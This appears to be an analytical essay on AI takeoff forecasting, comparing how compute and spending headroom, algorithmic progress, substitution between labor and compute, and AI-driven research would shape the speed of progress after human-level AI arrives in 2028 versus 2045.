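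growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth in experiment compute

In this formula, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At OpenAI the ratio λ/β is about 0.95, so in the long run algorithms improve nearly as fast as compute grows. Within a family of models, 1% more training compute goes with about 0.45% more time horizon. Counting both the added compute and the better algorithms gives 0.45 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.9, so time horizon should grow almost as fast as compute, and halving compute growth should halve growth in time horizon. From 2018 to 2025, compute and time horizon did grow at nearly the same rate at OpenAI.

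As a check, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where algorithms hardly vary. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rises with compute in a roughly straight line, with the same slope for both families. However, the largest models fall slightly below the line, and two families are a small sample.

The forecast then uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which stay near the past trend until about 2028 and then slow. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. AI that completes week-long tasks is delayed by only two years in the main version, but by seven if returns to compute level off, and there are hints of this in the largest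 models.

Progress since then has been much faster than even the forecast without a slowdown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings away, so on that trend AI would reach it around September 2027, two years before the earlier paper's fast case.

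That casts doubt on the rule that time horizon grows in proportion to compute, though it doesn't refute the forecast slowdown, which starts only around 2028. Going from a doubling every seven months to one every 3.6 months means growing almost twice as fast in orders of magnitude. Under that rule, compute growth would have had to rise from 4x a year to about 15x. Compute spending has been growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, which with cheaper chips means roughly 4x to 6x in compute, so something else must have helped.

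The faster growth in time horizons could come from AI speeding up research or from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. The timing favors reinforcement learning for at least part of the change, because *METR Time Horizons* found that horizons were already doubling about every 3.5 months among models from 2025, when AI agents were much weaker researchers.

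Measurement error probably explains little of it. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, it warned that growth rates on the old and new sets are not directly comparable over the whole period (METR, 2026). But ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the current pace.

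The paper also tests a version of the formula in which human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6x a year. When the formula includes this growth, halving compute growth cuts growth in time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so the forecast barely changes.

After human-level AI arrives, however, research labor could grow far faster than 1.6x a year. With the paper's values, labor would have to grow nearly tenfold a year to make up for compute growth falling from 4x to 1.7x. No company could hire people that fast, but a company might be able to add AI researchers at that rate, at least for a year or two. The result depends on whether the formula still holds when labor becomes so abundant relative to compute.

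### How far labor can replace compute

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labor can replace compute. If it is high, a lab short of chips can get the same results with more researchers. If it is zero, extra researchers are useless without more compute, just as extra drivers are useless without more trucks.

Suppose that in research, labor has a weight of one third and compute has a weight of two thirds. The next table shows how much research output rises when labor increases and compute stays fixed.

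| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16x | No limit |
| 1 | 4.6x | No limit |
| 0.87 | 3.4x | 15x |
| 0.5 | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x |

Small differences in the elasticity matter a lot once it is below one. In the running example, AI researchers have to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of between 1.7 and 5.3 to cancel the slowdown in compute. With the weights used there, no number of AI researchers could achieve even the 1.7x speedup if the elasticity were below about 0.57, while enough of them could achieve the full 5.3x if it were above about 0.80. The AI Futures Model uses 0.87, by Kwa's account, and separately caps the gain from extra coding labor at 15x.

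*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the best-known attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, finds in its baseline model that they are strong substitutes. When the paper allows for experiments getting more expensive as the largest models grow, the estimate falls to about zero, which would mean that labor can barely substitute for compute. The paper's data on research compute and wages are limited.

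The second answer is right if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments near the scale of the largest models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It finds that much of the measured progress in algorithms from 2017 to 2023 may come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. These changes look far less valuable when measured on small models. Researchers without large computers might have missed them, and part of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from having more compute.

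On the other hand, if the supply of chips stops growing, the largest models stop growing, and so does the compute needed for an experiment at their scale. The estimate near zero comes from years when labs had to keep buying more compute just to run experiments of the same relative size. AI researchers might also waste less compute than people do by checking code for bugs before a run, stopping hopeless runs early and choosing experiments better, and data on human labs does not reflect these savings.

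The speed of AI progress also depends on what kind of work improves AI. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of public training methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Some work on data, such as writing and checking examples, needs labor more than experiments, and human-level AI could do much of it. But Patel and Han's training runs were more than a million times smaller than the largest ones, and labs also use a lot of compute to generate and filter data.

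### Whether software could drive a takeoff alone

Software can drive a takeoff alone only if its feedback loop speeds up over time without any new chips.

Suppose AI does all the research labor on a fixed set of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If labor's share of research is *s*, progress speeds up on its own when:

*s* × λ / β > 1

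*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses 0.67 for labor's share and 0.95 for λ / β. Their product is 0.64, which is too low to meet the condition. Kwa's model gives labor a share of 12% to 35%, and it meets the condition only in a small part of its ranges, where labor's share is near the maximum and ideas get harder to find unusually slowly.

The effect can be large even when the return is below the threshold. Suppose human-level AI multiplies research labor by ten overnight. With a return of 0.64, the first round of improvements makes algorithms 10^0.64, or about 4.4, times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, who find further improvements, in ever smaller rounds. The total efficiency gain is 10^(0.64 / 0.36), or about 60 times, with no new chips. This might take years, and progress would then slow down, but the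 gain would exceed that from all the extra compute the running example provides in four years.

The formula also leaves out that better algorithms make AI more capable as well as more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats these as separate effects. Greater efficiency gives more AI labor per chip, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Once AI has reached human level, that share is close to zero, but AI can still become better than people at choosing which experiments to run. Kwa leaves this ability out of the simpler model, and says takeoff could be faster than it predicts if superhuman judgment made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. This possibility is the strongest reason to think the calculations above are too pessimistic, but nobody has good data on it. It helps explain why Forethought could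 give about even odds that software progress would speed up on its own, while these formulas suggest it would not.

Another test compares current AI with the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By its very rough calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. A fourfold gain in productivity from AI, which the paper describes as very likely an overestimate, equals 9% per point. AI therefore fell short of the threshold over the period studied, though not by much. The paper says the relevant quantities need continual measurement.

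### Adding physical limits to the feedback loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines the feedback from better AI with a limit on hardware. The model compares how much a gain in capability speeds up research with how quickly research gets harder:

reproduction number = (share of the gain that reaches the next system × gain in research productivity) / rate at which research gets harder

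When the reproduction number is above one, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round, much as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. When it is below one, the improvement's effects fade. In the simplest version, extra compute speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number, so it can't make a fading process self-amplifying. It might in practice, if it made AI researchers more useful.

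The time needed to build each new system also limits the speed of AI progress. However much research a lab does, small improvements can't grow faster than ln(reproduction number) / delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and Burtsev's delay of half a year, they can double at most about once every ten months. Once progress reaches that limit, more chips would help only if they shortened the delay.

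Burtsev then adds the constraint that a system can be deployed only if there is enough compute to run it. *Physical headroom* in this model is the compute available when software first reaches human level, divided by the compute that human-level AI needs. Unlike spending headroom and compute headroom, this ratio covers only existing chips, not how many more the world could buy.

In the illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and the available compute grows 28% a year. Without a hardware limit, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 11.8 years. The times in the table follow from these assumptions.

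| Physical headroom | Effect on human-level AI | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 11.8 years |
| 2 | None | About 15.6 years |
| 0.75 | About 1.2 years later | About 18.4 years |

With headroom of 8, compute grows 19-fold in 11.8 years, to about 150 times what human-level AI needs, so hardware never limits progress. With headroom of 2, compute reaches only 38 times that level, and a shortage of chips delays superintelligence. With headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough hardware to run human-level AI when the software is ready.

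Burtsev chose all these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure any of them. The 11.8 years assume weak feedback. In the same model, getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes less than half a year with stronger feedback and 72 years with none.

The useful part is the relationship between the numbers. If hardware is the limit, the takeoff takes at least:

ln(extra compute needed / physical headroom) / growth rate of compute

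In the running example, compute grows 1.68x a year, or 0.52 in the formula's units. If superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute and physical headroom is 8, the takeoff takes at least 4.9 years. If it needs only 10 times as much, hardware delays the takeoff by at most five months. The compute requirement is net of improvements in algorithms, so it depends on the disputed question of software progress. Fast algorithmic progress could bring the requirement below 8 times, and then the chips already installed would be enough.

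### Evidence from 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to a direct measurement of AI-driven progress. METR researchers had unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

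Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Applied to the running example, where compute grows more slowly, the doubling would more than cancel the slowdown if algorithms kept improving at the same rate regardless of compute. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute, the doubling would bring overall progress back to only about 70% to 80% of its recent pace.

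The doubling might not carry over at all to a period of slower compute growth. Anthropic's compute spending grew almost fourfold over the year to mid-2026, so its AI researchers have had plenty of new chips for experiments. A shortage of compute would hardly show up under those conditions, so its absence is little evidence of what happens when growth falls to 1.7x a year.

AI may also have contributed less to Anthropic's recent acceleration than it seems. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If both companies got the same one-time boost at different dates, Anthropic's acceleration is weak evidence of AI improving itself. This explanation fits the public scores well,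 though METR's researchers also saw internal evidence that outsiders can't check.

OpenAI's data on pretraining provide a second case. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.07 in the three years before the change and by almost 0.12 in the nine months after it.

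This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining suddenly started improving much faster. Under ordinary scaling laws, steady growth in compute should make loss fall more and more slowly, so steady growth alone can't explain the speedup. But a chart of loss against release dates can't show whether the cause was a jump in the size of training runs, better algorithms found by people, or better algorithms found by AI. Distinguishing these would require knowing how much compute was used to train each model, and ideally comparing the losses of models trained using old and new methods with the same amount of compute.

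Part of the break could be measurement error. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The sample of code is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it splits text into units, which may affect the comparison.

Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes AI useful. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stresses the same gap. Broader measures of capability show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one METR hypothesis,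 that models differ in how well they use additional output. So a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean AI as a whole is progressing seven times as fast.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues for a simpler explanation of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and then quickly scale up on chips it already had. If this is right, the break provides little evidence about AI replacing compute. It would be a small example of what unused compute can do, with two years of delayed progress arriving within about six months. A developer that reached human-level AI while already using all its chips would have no such reserve.

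## Comparing an early arrival of human-level AI with a late one

If AI spending stays on its trend, human-level AI at the end of 2028 would arrive with spending headroom of about three. By the argument in the first section, takeoff would then be slower than if human-level AI arrived later with more headroom. In Davidson's 2023 model, by contrast, AI that was easier to build arrived earlier and took off faster.

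Both results can be right. When Davidson built the model, the largest training run used a tiny share of the world's chips and investors had barely begun to pay for more, so an early arrival of human-level AI would have come near the start of the boom in spending and computing power. By 2028, the boom will no longer be in its early stages.

### Why early meant fast in Davidson's model

Davidson divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train human-level AI than to train AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. Davidson calls this distance the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and guesses that it is four orders of magnitude, though it could be anywhere from one to eight.

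The evidence for that guess is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson thinks two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about two orders of magnitude. The gap could be wide because AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so it might automate the first fifth of tasks long before the last fifth. It could also be narrow, since fitting AI into part of a job is awkward and companies may wait until AI can do nearly the whole job.

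The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run. It depends on algorithms, price-performance, world spending on AI chips and the share of those chips in the largest run. That share can rise fastest, because nobody has to build anything. In the full version of the study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates how far it could rise:

- The world's separate graphics chips could do about 2 × 10^28 operations in a year of nonstop use. Including the processors in phones and PCs, the figure is about 2 × 10^29.
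- One training run could realistically use 10% of that, for example by occupying 30% of the chips for four months.
- The largest known run in July 2022 used about 2 × 10^24 operations.

The largest training run could grow by three to four orders of magnitude without any new chips. Davidson expected spending on the largest run to grow 400-fold by 2030 and the world's supply of chips to grow about fivefold. The largest run would then outgrow the chip supply about 80-fold, which would use up roughly two of those orders of magnitude and leave one or two.

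In a simple version of the model, where AI does not help with research, effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and by 0.4 afterward. The table gives the resulting number of years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks.

| Effective-compute gap | Share cannot rise | Share can rise 10-fold | Share can rise 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 5.0 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
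| 10,000-fold | 10 years | 7.5 years | 5.7 years |

If the share still has room to grow, crossing the gap takes up to about two fifths less time, and a smaller gap reduces the time further. In Davidson's simulations, AI's contribution to research then cuts the time by another factor of about 2.5.

Developers cross the gap faster if human-level AI takes less compute to train, for two reasons. The gap can't be larger than the distance between today's biggest training run and human-level AI, so a low requirement keeps it small. Developers also start crossing it while the largest run uses a low share of chips, which leaves them room to increase that share. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with a median training requirement of about 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms, then repeated them with a median of about 10^31. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks moved from 2043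 to 2034, and the median time to get there from AI that could automate 20% of them fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

These figures describe the years before human-level AI, while the running example starts when it arrives. A developer that raises its share of chips before then gets there sooner but has less room to raise its share further during the takeoff.

The headroom argument is already part of Davidson's model, which seems to contradict it. The full report points out that a sure way to avoid a sudden jump is to enlarge training runs before AI becomes very capable, so that there is no room to enlarge them further when it does. In a shorter essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson adds that much recent progress came from raising the share of chips used to train AI, which can't go on for long. Davidson also says there that if timelines are long, progress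 is more likely to have slowed by the time AI can do 20% of tasks.

Since then, developers have done much of what Davidson described. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so all of them could do about 6 × 10^29 in a year. A training run that used a tenth of that would be a little over 100 times as large as Grok 4's, which leaves room for about two orders of magnitude of growth. By November the world total had probably passed 30 million. A run that filled OpenAI's Abilene site for three and a half months would leave room for only about one more order of magnitude. Developers had only as much room left in 2026 as Davidson expected them to have in 2030.

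Investors also moved sooner than Davidson's model assumed. In the model, they recognize AI's potential and start spending heavily when AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. The simulations still show what happens if AI becomes capable before investment grows, but much of that investment has already happened.

### What Altman meant by a compute overhang

Four months before Davidson's summary came out, Altman had drawn the opposite connection in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, linking an earlier AGI to a slower takeoff. He named short timelines with a slow takeoff as the safest of four combinations of timeline and takeoff speed, partly because an early AGI would face less of a compute overhang.

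Readers disagreed about what that meant. In the thread *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that companies could still greatly increase their use of compute over the next few years, so if AGI came before they had done so, the overhang would be large. Another thought Altman meant that if people put off working on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

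The two commenters were measuring different things. The one who objected meant the computing power that developers could still buy, which is close to spending headroom and is large before a boom but small near its end. The one who replied meant the computing power that already exists, compared with what human-level AI needs to run. This second quantity grows when chips improve while algorithms stand still, as would happen if researchers stopped work for ten years and then resumed. It does not necessarily grow if researchers work throughout and human-level AI arrives as soon as there are enough chips to train it.

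On spending, the objection was right when Altman wrote. The five largest US cloud companies spent $155 billion in 2022, about 0.15% of world output. If AGI had arrived then, spending could have grown more than thirtyfold before reaching 5% of output. Altman's claim is much more plausible for 2028, but only because companies have increased their spending since then, leaving less room for growth.

Altman also wanted to build many more chips, and the essay *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that this conflicts with the worry about an overhang. Whether it does depends on when the new fabs open. If they open before human-level AI arrives and companies put the chips straight into data centers, spending will be higher at that point and headroom will be lower. If they open afterward, they add to compute headroom. If human-level AI arrives at the end of 2028, most fabs started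 in 2026 or later would open too late to use up headroom and would speed up the takeoff instead.

Altman has since changed the forecast. At a public event in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that AGI felt "pretty close," according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes Altman as also saying there, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought." Altman attributed this to OpenAI's internal models speeding up its research. This forecast pairs an early arrival with a fast takeoff, and spending plays no part in it. An executive's remark is weak evidence about takeoff, but this one suggests that Altman no longer relies on the 2023 argument.

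### How spending before arrival changes the software that is left

Spending more before human-level AI arrives may slow the takeoff, because it uses up room for later growth. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives a reason it might instead speed the takeoff up.

In that model, human-level AI requires a fixed amount of effective compute, set at 10^36 operations. Developers can reach it through more spending, better chips or better algorithms, each of which has limited room to grow. If they spend ten times as much to get there, they need algorithms only a tenth as efficient, which leaves algorithms ten times as much room to improve. The total room is the same, but more of it is in software. AI researchers can improve software faster than anyone can build data centers, so takeoff speeds up.

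A larger training budget also lets a developer run more AI researchers. Suppose a developer spends 100 times as much on training, using a model ten times as large and ten times as much data. After training, the same machines can run the model. They can do 100 times as many operations as the cluster used with the smaller budget, and each copy of the larger model needs ten times as many, so the developer can run ten times as many copies.

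When companies use up their spending room three times as fast before takeoff as in the model's baseline, the peak speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year with only the first effect. With both effects, it rises from 24 to 52. These numbers come from hand-picked settings and are far too high to use as forecasts, but the direction of the change follows from the model's structure.

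The result holds only if spending has not peaked when human-level AI arrives. If timelines are long and companies would have reached the spending ceiling by then anyway, spending more in the early years gives people better models to study beforehand but does not change the takeoff.

A commenter objected that the model treats the room for spending as fixed, when it has been doubling every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips. Spending faster today makes human-level AI arrive sooner, which leaves less time for that room to grow. This objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. A more serious weakness is that the model assumes software has the most room to grow and improves fastest. If AI research depends heavily on compute for experiments, developers would use the extra room in software slowly, and heavy spending before arrival would slow the takeoff after all.

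### Arrival as the buildout slows

Vladimir Nesov's 2026 forecast *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, cited earlier on chip supply, describes human-level AI that arrives just as compute growth runs out. Nesov also wrote *Slowdown After 2028*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors.

Nesov expects AI to automate the building of new models between 2028 and 2032. Such AI would reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person, but it would learn slowly. To learn a deep new skill, it would have to design training tasks and then train a new model, which takes weeks or months. Most inventions build on earlier ones, so an AI that thinks quickly but has to wait months to absorb each discovery might not get ahead of human science very fast. More compute would speed up this cycle, but automating people's part of it wouldn't help much, because people are not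 what slows it down.

The amount needed is enormous. Nesov expects the largest model of 2031 to train on 10 gigawatts of chips. Speeding up the cycle a thousandfold would take 10,000 gigawatts of the same chips, or more than 60 years of production at the 160 gigawatts a year that fabs reach by 2032 in the running example. Only an industrial explosion could supply that, and Nesov dates its stages as follows:

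| Stage | Dates |
|---|---|
| AI automates the building of new models | 2028–2032 |
| AI makes robots useful for most work | 2030–2034 |
| Robot-run industry can support as much compute construction as human industry | 2034–2039 |
| Compute construction is 1,000 times larger | 2044–2050 |

The last stage assumes that robot-run industry doubles every year, which is close to Binder's rate for an economy that reinvests nearly everything.

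Nesov meant twenty years as an upper bound on how long takeoff would take if nobody finds a better way for AI to learn, though several commenters mistook it for a prediction. In the comments, Nesov gives a 50% chance that takeoff happens by 2032, before the worst of the compute slowdown. New methods that fail at smaller scale might work in the last years of the boom, and the AI of those years might find simple improvements that people have missed.

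Commenters thought even the upper bound was too slow. One doubted that a single weakness, the inability to learn continuously, could hold AI back for a decade while so many people were working on it. Another expected the later stages to come a few years sooner because investors would pay for robots well before they were profitable, as they did with data centers. Nesov replied that continual learning is a very old problem, so another 15 years without a solution would not be very surprising.

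The forecast partly supports the headroom argument. If human-level AI arrives at the end of the boom, the timing hardly matters as long as software needs no breakthrough or someone finds one quickly, but it could delay takeoff by ten years or more if a needed breakthrough doesn't come. Even someone who expects a severe compute slowdown gives the two outcomes about equal odds.

### Position on the spending curve

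These forecasts differ on when human-level AI will arrive but largely agree on how spending affects the speed of progress afterwards. In Davidson's model, progress after an early arrival is fast because companies have not yet raised their use of chips. In Nesov's, progress after an arrival around 2030 can be slow because that increase has already happened. The backfire model's results also depend on whether investment has peaked. Altman's 2023 argument is the exception because, on its most sensible reading, it is mainly about existing chips, not spending.

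What matters for spending headroom is therefore how far spending has already risen when human-level AI arrives. The formula makes this plain if both amounts are written as shares of world output:

spending headroom = (ceiling share × output) / (actual share × output) = ceiling share / actual share

The factor by which AI spending can still grow is the largest share of output that investors would commit to AI, divided by the share AI already takes. Total output cancels out of this ratio, so a later and richer world has more room only if AI takes a smaller share of output when human-level AI arrives, or if investors are willing to commit a larger one.

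A single developer can still grow by taking chips from others. Epoch AI argues that once the top labs can no longer grow this way, keeping up their pace would require dramatic economic changes, because total chip production would have to speed up.

### Four arrivals compared

Four cases illustrate the rule. In the first, human-level AI arrives at the end of 2022, just as the boom began. The second is the running example. In the other two, it arrives in 2045, once with AI spending still at the ceiling and once after spending has fallen back to 0.5% of output. The ceiling is 5% of output in all four cases. If world output keeps growing 4.7% a year in dollar terms after 2031, it will be about $300 trillion in 2045.

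| Arrival | AI spending | Ceiling | Spending headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | $0.155 trillion | $5 trillion | 32 |
| End of 2028 | $2.4 trillion | $6.9 trillion | 2.9 |
| 2045, spending at the ceiling | $15 trillion | $15 trillion | 1 |
| 2045, spending at 0.5% of output | $1.5 trillion | $15 trillion | 10 |

The figure for 2022 is, if anything, too low, because much of that $155 billion had nothing to do with AI. The economy is the same in both 2045 cases, but headroom differs by a factor of ten.

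Compute headroom differs less between the two dates, because money can't buy chips that fabs haven't made. The next table estimates how much the world's AI compute would grow in the four years after arrival. The 2028 figures are the earlier estimates, in which either power or chips set the limit. The 2045 figures assume that chips last five years and that spending at the ceiling grows only as fast as the economy. In the last row, spending grows by 30% to 70% a year. The low end is roughly the pace at which ASML plans to raise deliveries of EUV machines, and the high end is the pace of the present boom. The two columns differ in how fast chips improve, measured per watt for 2028 and per dollar for 2045.

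| Arrival | Chips improve 1.2x a year | Chips improve 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 6- to 8-fold | 10- to 14-fold |
| 2045, spending at the ceiling | 2.5-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 2045, spending at 0.5% of output | 4- to 10-fold | 9- to 20-fold |

No estimate is needed for 2022, because the boom happened even without human-level AI to attract investors. At the growth rates given earlier, the world's AI compute grew roughly 90-fold in four years. Part of that growth came from a one-time shift of fab capacity to AI, but it still shows how quickly compute can grow when a boom starts from a low level.

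Computing power grows most slowly if human-level AI arrives in 2045 with spending already at its ceiling. After many years of steady spending, new chips mostly replace old ones, and total computing power grows only because each batch is better and the economy is a little larger. In 2028, by contrast, most of the world's AI chips will be less than two years old, and companies will still be adding more every year.

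It is more surprising that tenfold spending headroom in 2045 allows about the same four-year growth as threefold headroom in 2028. This is because fabs and power plants in 2045 would be sized for an AI industry that takes 0.5% of output, and expanding them would take years. The extra headroom matters more later on. If spending grew 70% a year, it would reach $12.5 trillion after four years, still well below the ceiling, which would have risen to $18 trillion. Growth of 30% a year could continue for many more years. In the running example, spending gets close to the ceiling by 2031 or 2032.

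How recently spending fell also matters. If investors lost confidence in 2043, there would be half-empty data centers and idle fabs in 2045, and compute could recover very quickly. If they lost it in 2030, most of the equipment would be worn out or obsolete by 2045, and the engineers who knew how to expand production would have left the industry.

A late arrival can leave more headroom even if AI spending never crashes. In the running example, AI spending is 1.7% of output at arrival, so with the same ceiling, headroom would be larger at any later date when that share is smaller. If companies held spending at $2.4 trillion from 2028 to 2045, it would fall to 0.8% of output and headroom would be about six. Flat spending seems quite plausible if AI turns out to be useful but not transformative for a long time, and it is probably what people imagine when they say that a later world would have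 more money to put into AI.

### Chips already installed

Headroom is how much more computing power the world could buy, but the world would already own far more in 2045 than in 2028. A dollar buys about 22 times as much computing in 2045 as in 2028 if price-performance improves 1.2x a year, and about 300 times as much if it improves 1.4x a year. At those rates, companies spending at the ceiling would add between 140 and 1,900 times as much computing power each year as in 2028. Even if they spent only 0.5% of output, they would add between 14 and 190 times as much.

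Whether this speeds up the takeoff depends on why human-level AI took so long. Suppose it was late because nobody had found the right algorithm, and the algorithm needs no more computing power than the world had in 2028. Then a developer could run vast numbers of AI researchers and train much larger models as soon as the algorithm was ready, without buying more hardware. If human-level AI was late because it needed nearly all the computing power of 2045, there would be no such spare computing power. Burtsev calls the ratio of available to required computing power "physical headroom", and it can be large even when spending headroom is one.

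If human-level AI arrives in 2045 with spending already at its ceiling, takeoff could be either the slowest of the four cases or one of the fastest. Compute would grow slowly from then on, but if AI had only lacked an algorithmic idea, developers might not need more compute. This is probably the best version of Altman's argument, since AI would arrive late and with a large overhang of existing chips. However, it requires that algorithms, not compute, held AI back, and most of the progress described in earlier sections has depended on both.

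### Early arrival as evidence that AI is easy

Suppose someone knows for certain that human-level AI will arrive at the end of 2028. The date's position on the spending curve suggests limited room for more compute after arrival. The date also implies that human-level AI is easier to build than many people thought, which points toward a faster takeoff.

A comment under *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* lists three ways to reach AGI sooner: cheaper computing, more spending and better algorithms. These leave different amounts of room to grow afterward. If companies reach human-level AI in 2028 by using all of the world's largest data center for months, they can't train a much bigger model until they build a bigger data center. If a new algorithm lets them do it with 1% of that data center, they can train a model 100 times as large the following month. Spending headroom is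 2.9 in both cases, because it depends on total AI spending and not on how much of that spending it took to reach human-level AI.

In Davidson's model, earlier arrival of human-level AI can go with either a faster or a slower takeoff. Across different levels of difficulty, it goes with a faster one, for the reasons given above. But if difficulty stays fixed, a wider gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them means that partly capable AI exists sooner and has longer to help with research. Human-level AI then arrives earlier, but the takeoff, measured from 20%, is slower. Which pattern appears in a set of dates and speeds depends on which assumptions varied more.

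The distinction matters most for decisions. A forecaster asking what would follow an arrival in 2028 should treat the early date as evidence that human-level AI is easy to build, but someone deciding whether to speed up AI development should not, because spending more to get there sooner doesn't make it any easier to build. Altman's 2023 argument is about whether to speed up, so the fact that easy AI tends to come early and take off fast doesn't refute it. The backfire model comes closer to answering his argument. In that model, short timelines might come with gentler takeoffs, but shortening them through more spending would probably make takeoff faster.

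A shortage of computing power could make easy AI take off more slowly. Davidson notes that if human-level AI needed less than about 10^28 operations to train, there might not be enough computing power to run many copies of it, so it couldn't speed up research much. This concern was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now. If one AI worker needs as much computing power as the rough brain estimate used earlier, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could in theory run more than a million at once. Even if the real number were a hundred times lower, it would be far more than the number of researchers at any AI company.

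### What would reverse the comparison

On the running example's trend, AI spending would have more room to grow if human-level AI arrived in 2028 than if it arrived in 2045 with spending already at the ceiling. It would have less room than if human-level AI arrived in 2045 with AI spending at a small share of output. Several inputs could change that order.

Actual spending just before arrival is the least certain factor. If investors lost confidence in 2027 and AI spending fell to 0.5% of output in 2028, headroom would be ten, the same as in the late case with low spending. Compute could then grow much faster than in that case, because the data centers and fabs built during the boom would still be nearly new. An early arrival is therefore most likely to cause compute to grow rapidly if it comes shortly after a crash in spending.

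The ceiling could also differ between the two dates. If proof of human-level AI persuaded investors to commit 10% of output in 2028, headroom would double to 5.8. The same ceiling in 2045 would raise headroom by the same factor, so for the late case to match the early one, AI would still have to take no more than 1.7% of output in 2045. A higher ceiling changes the comparison only if it applies to just one of the dates. That could happen if governments took over the financing in 2028 because they feared a rival, or if 17 more years of useful but limited AI had made investors in 2045 more willing to invest.

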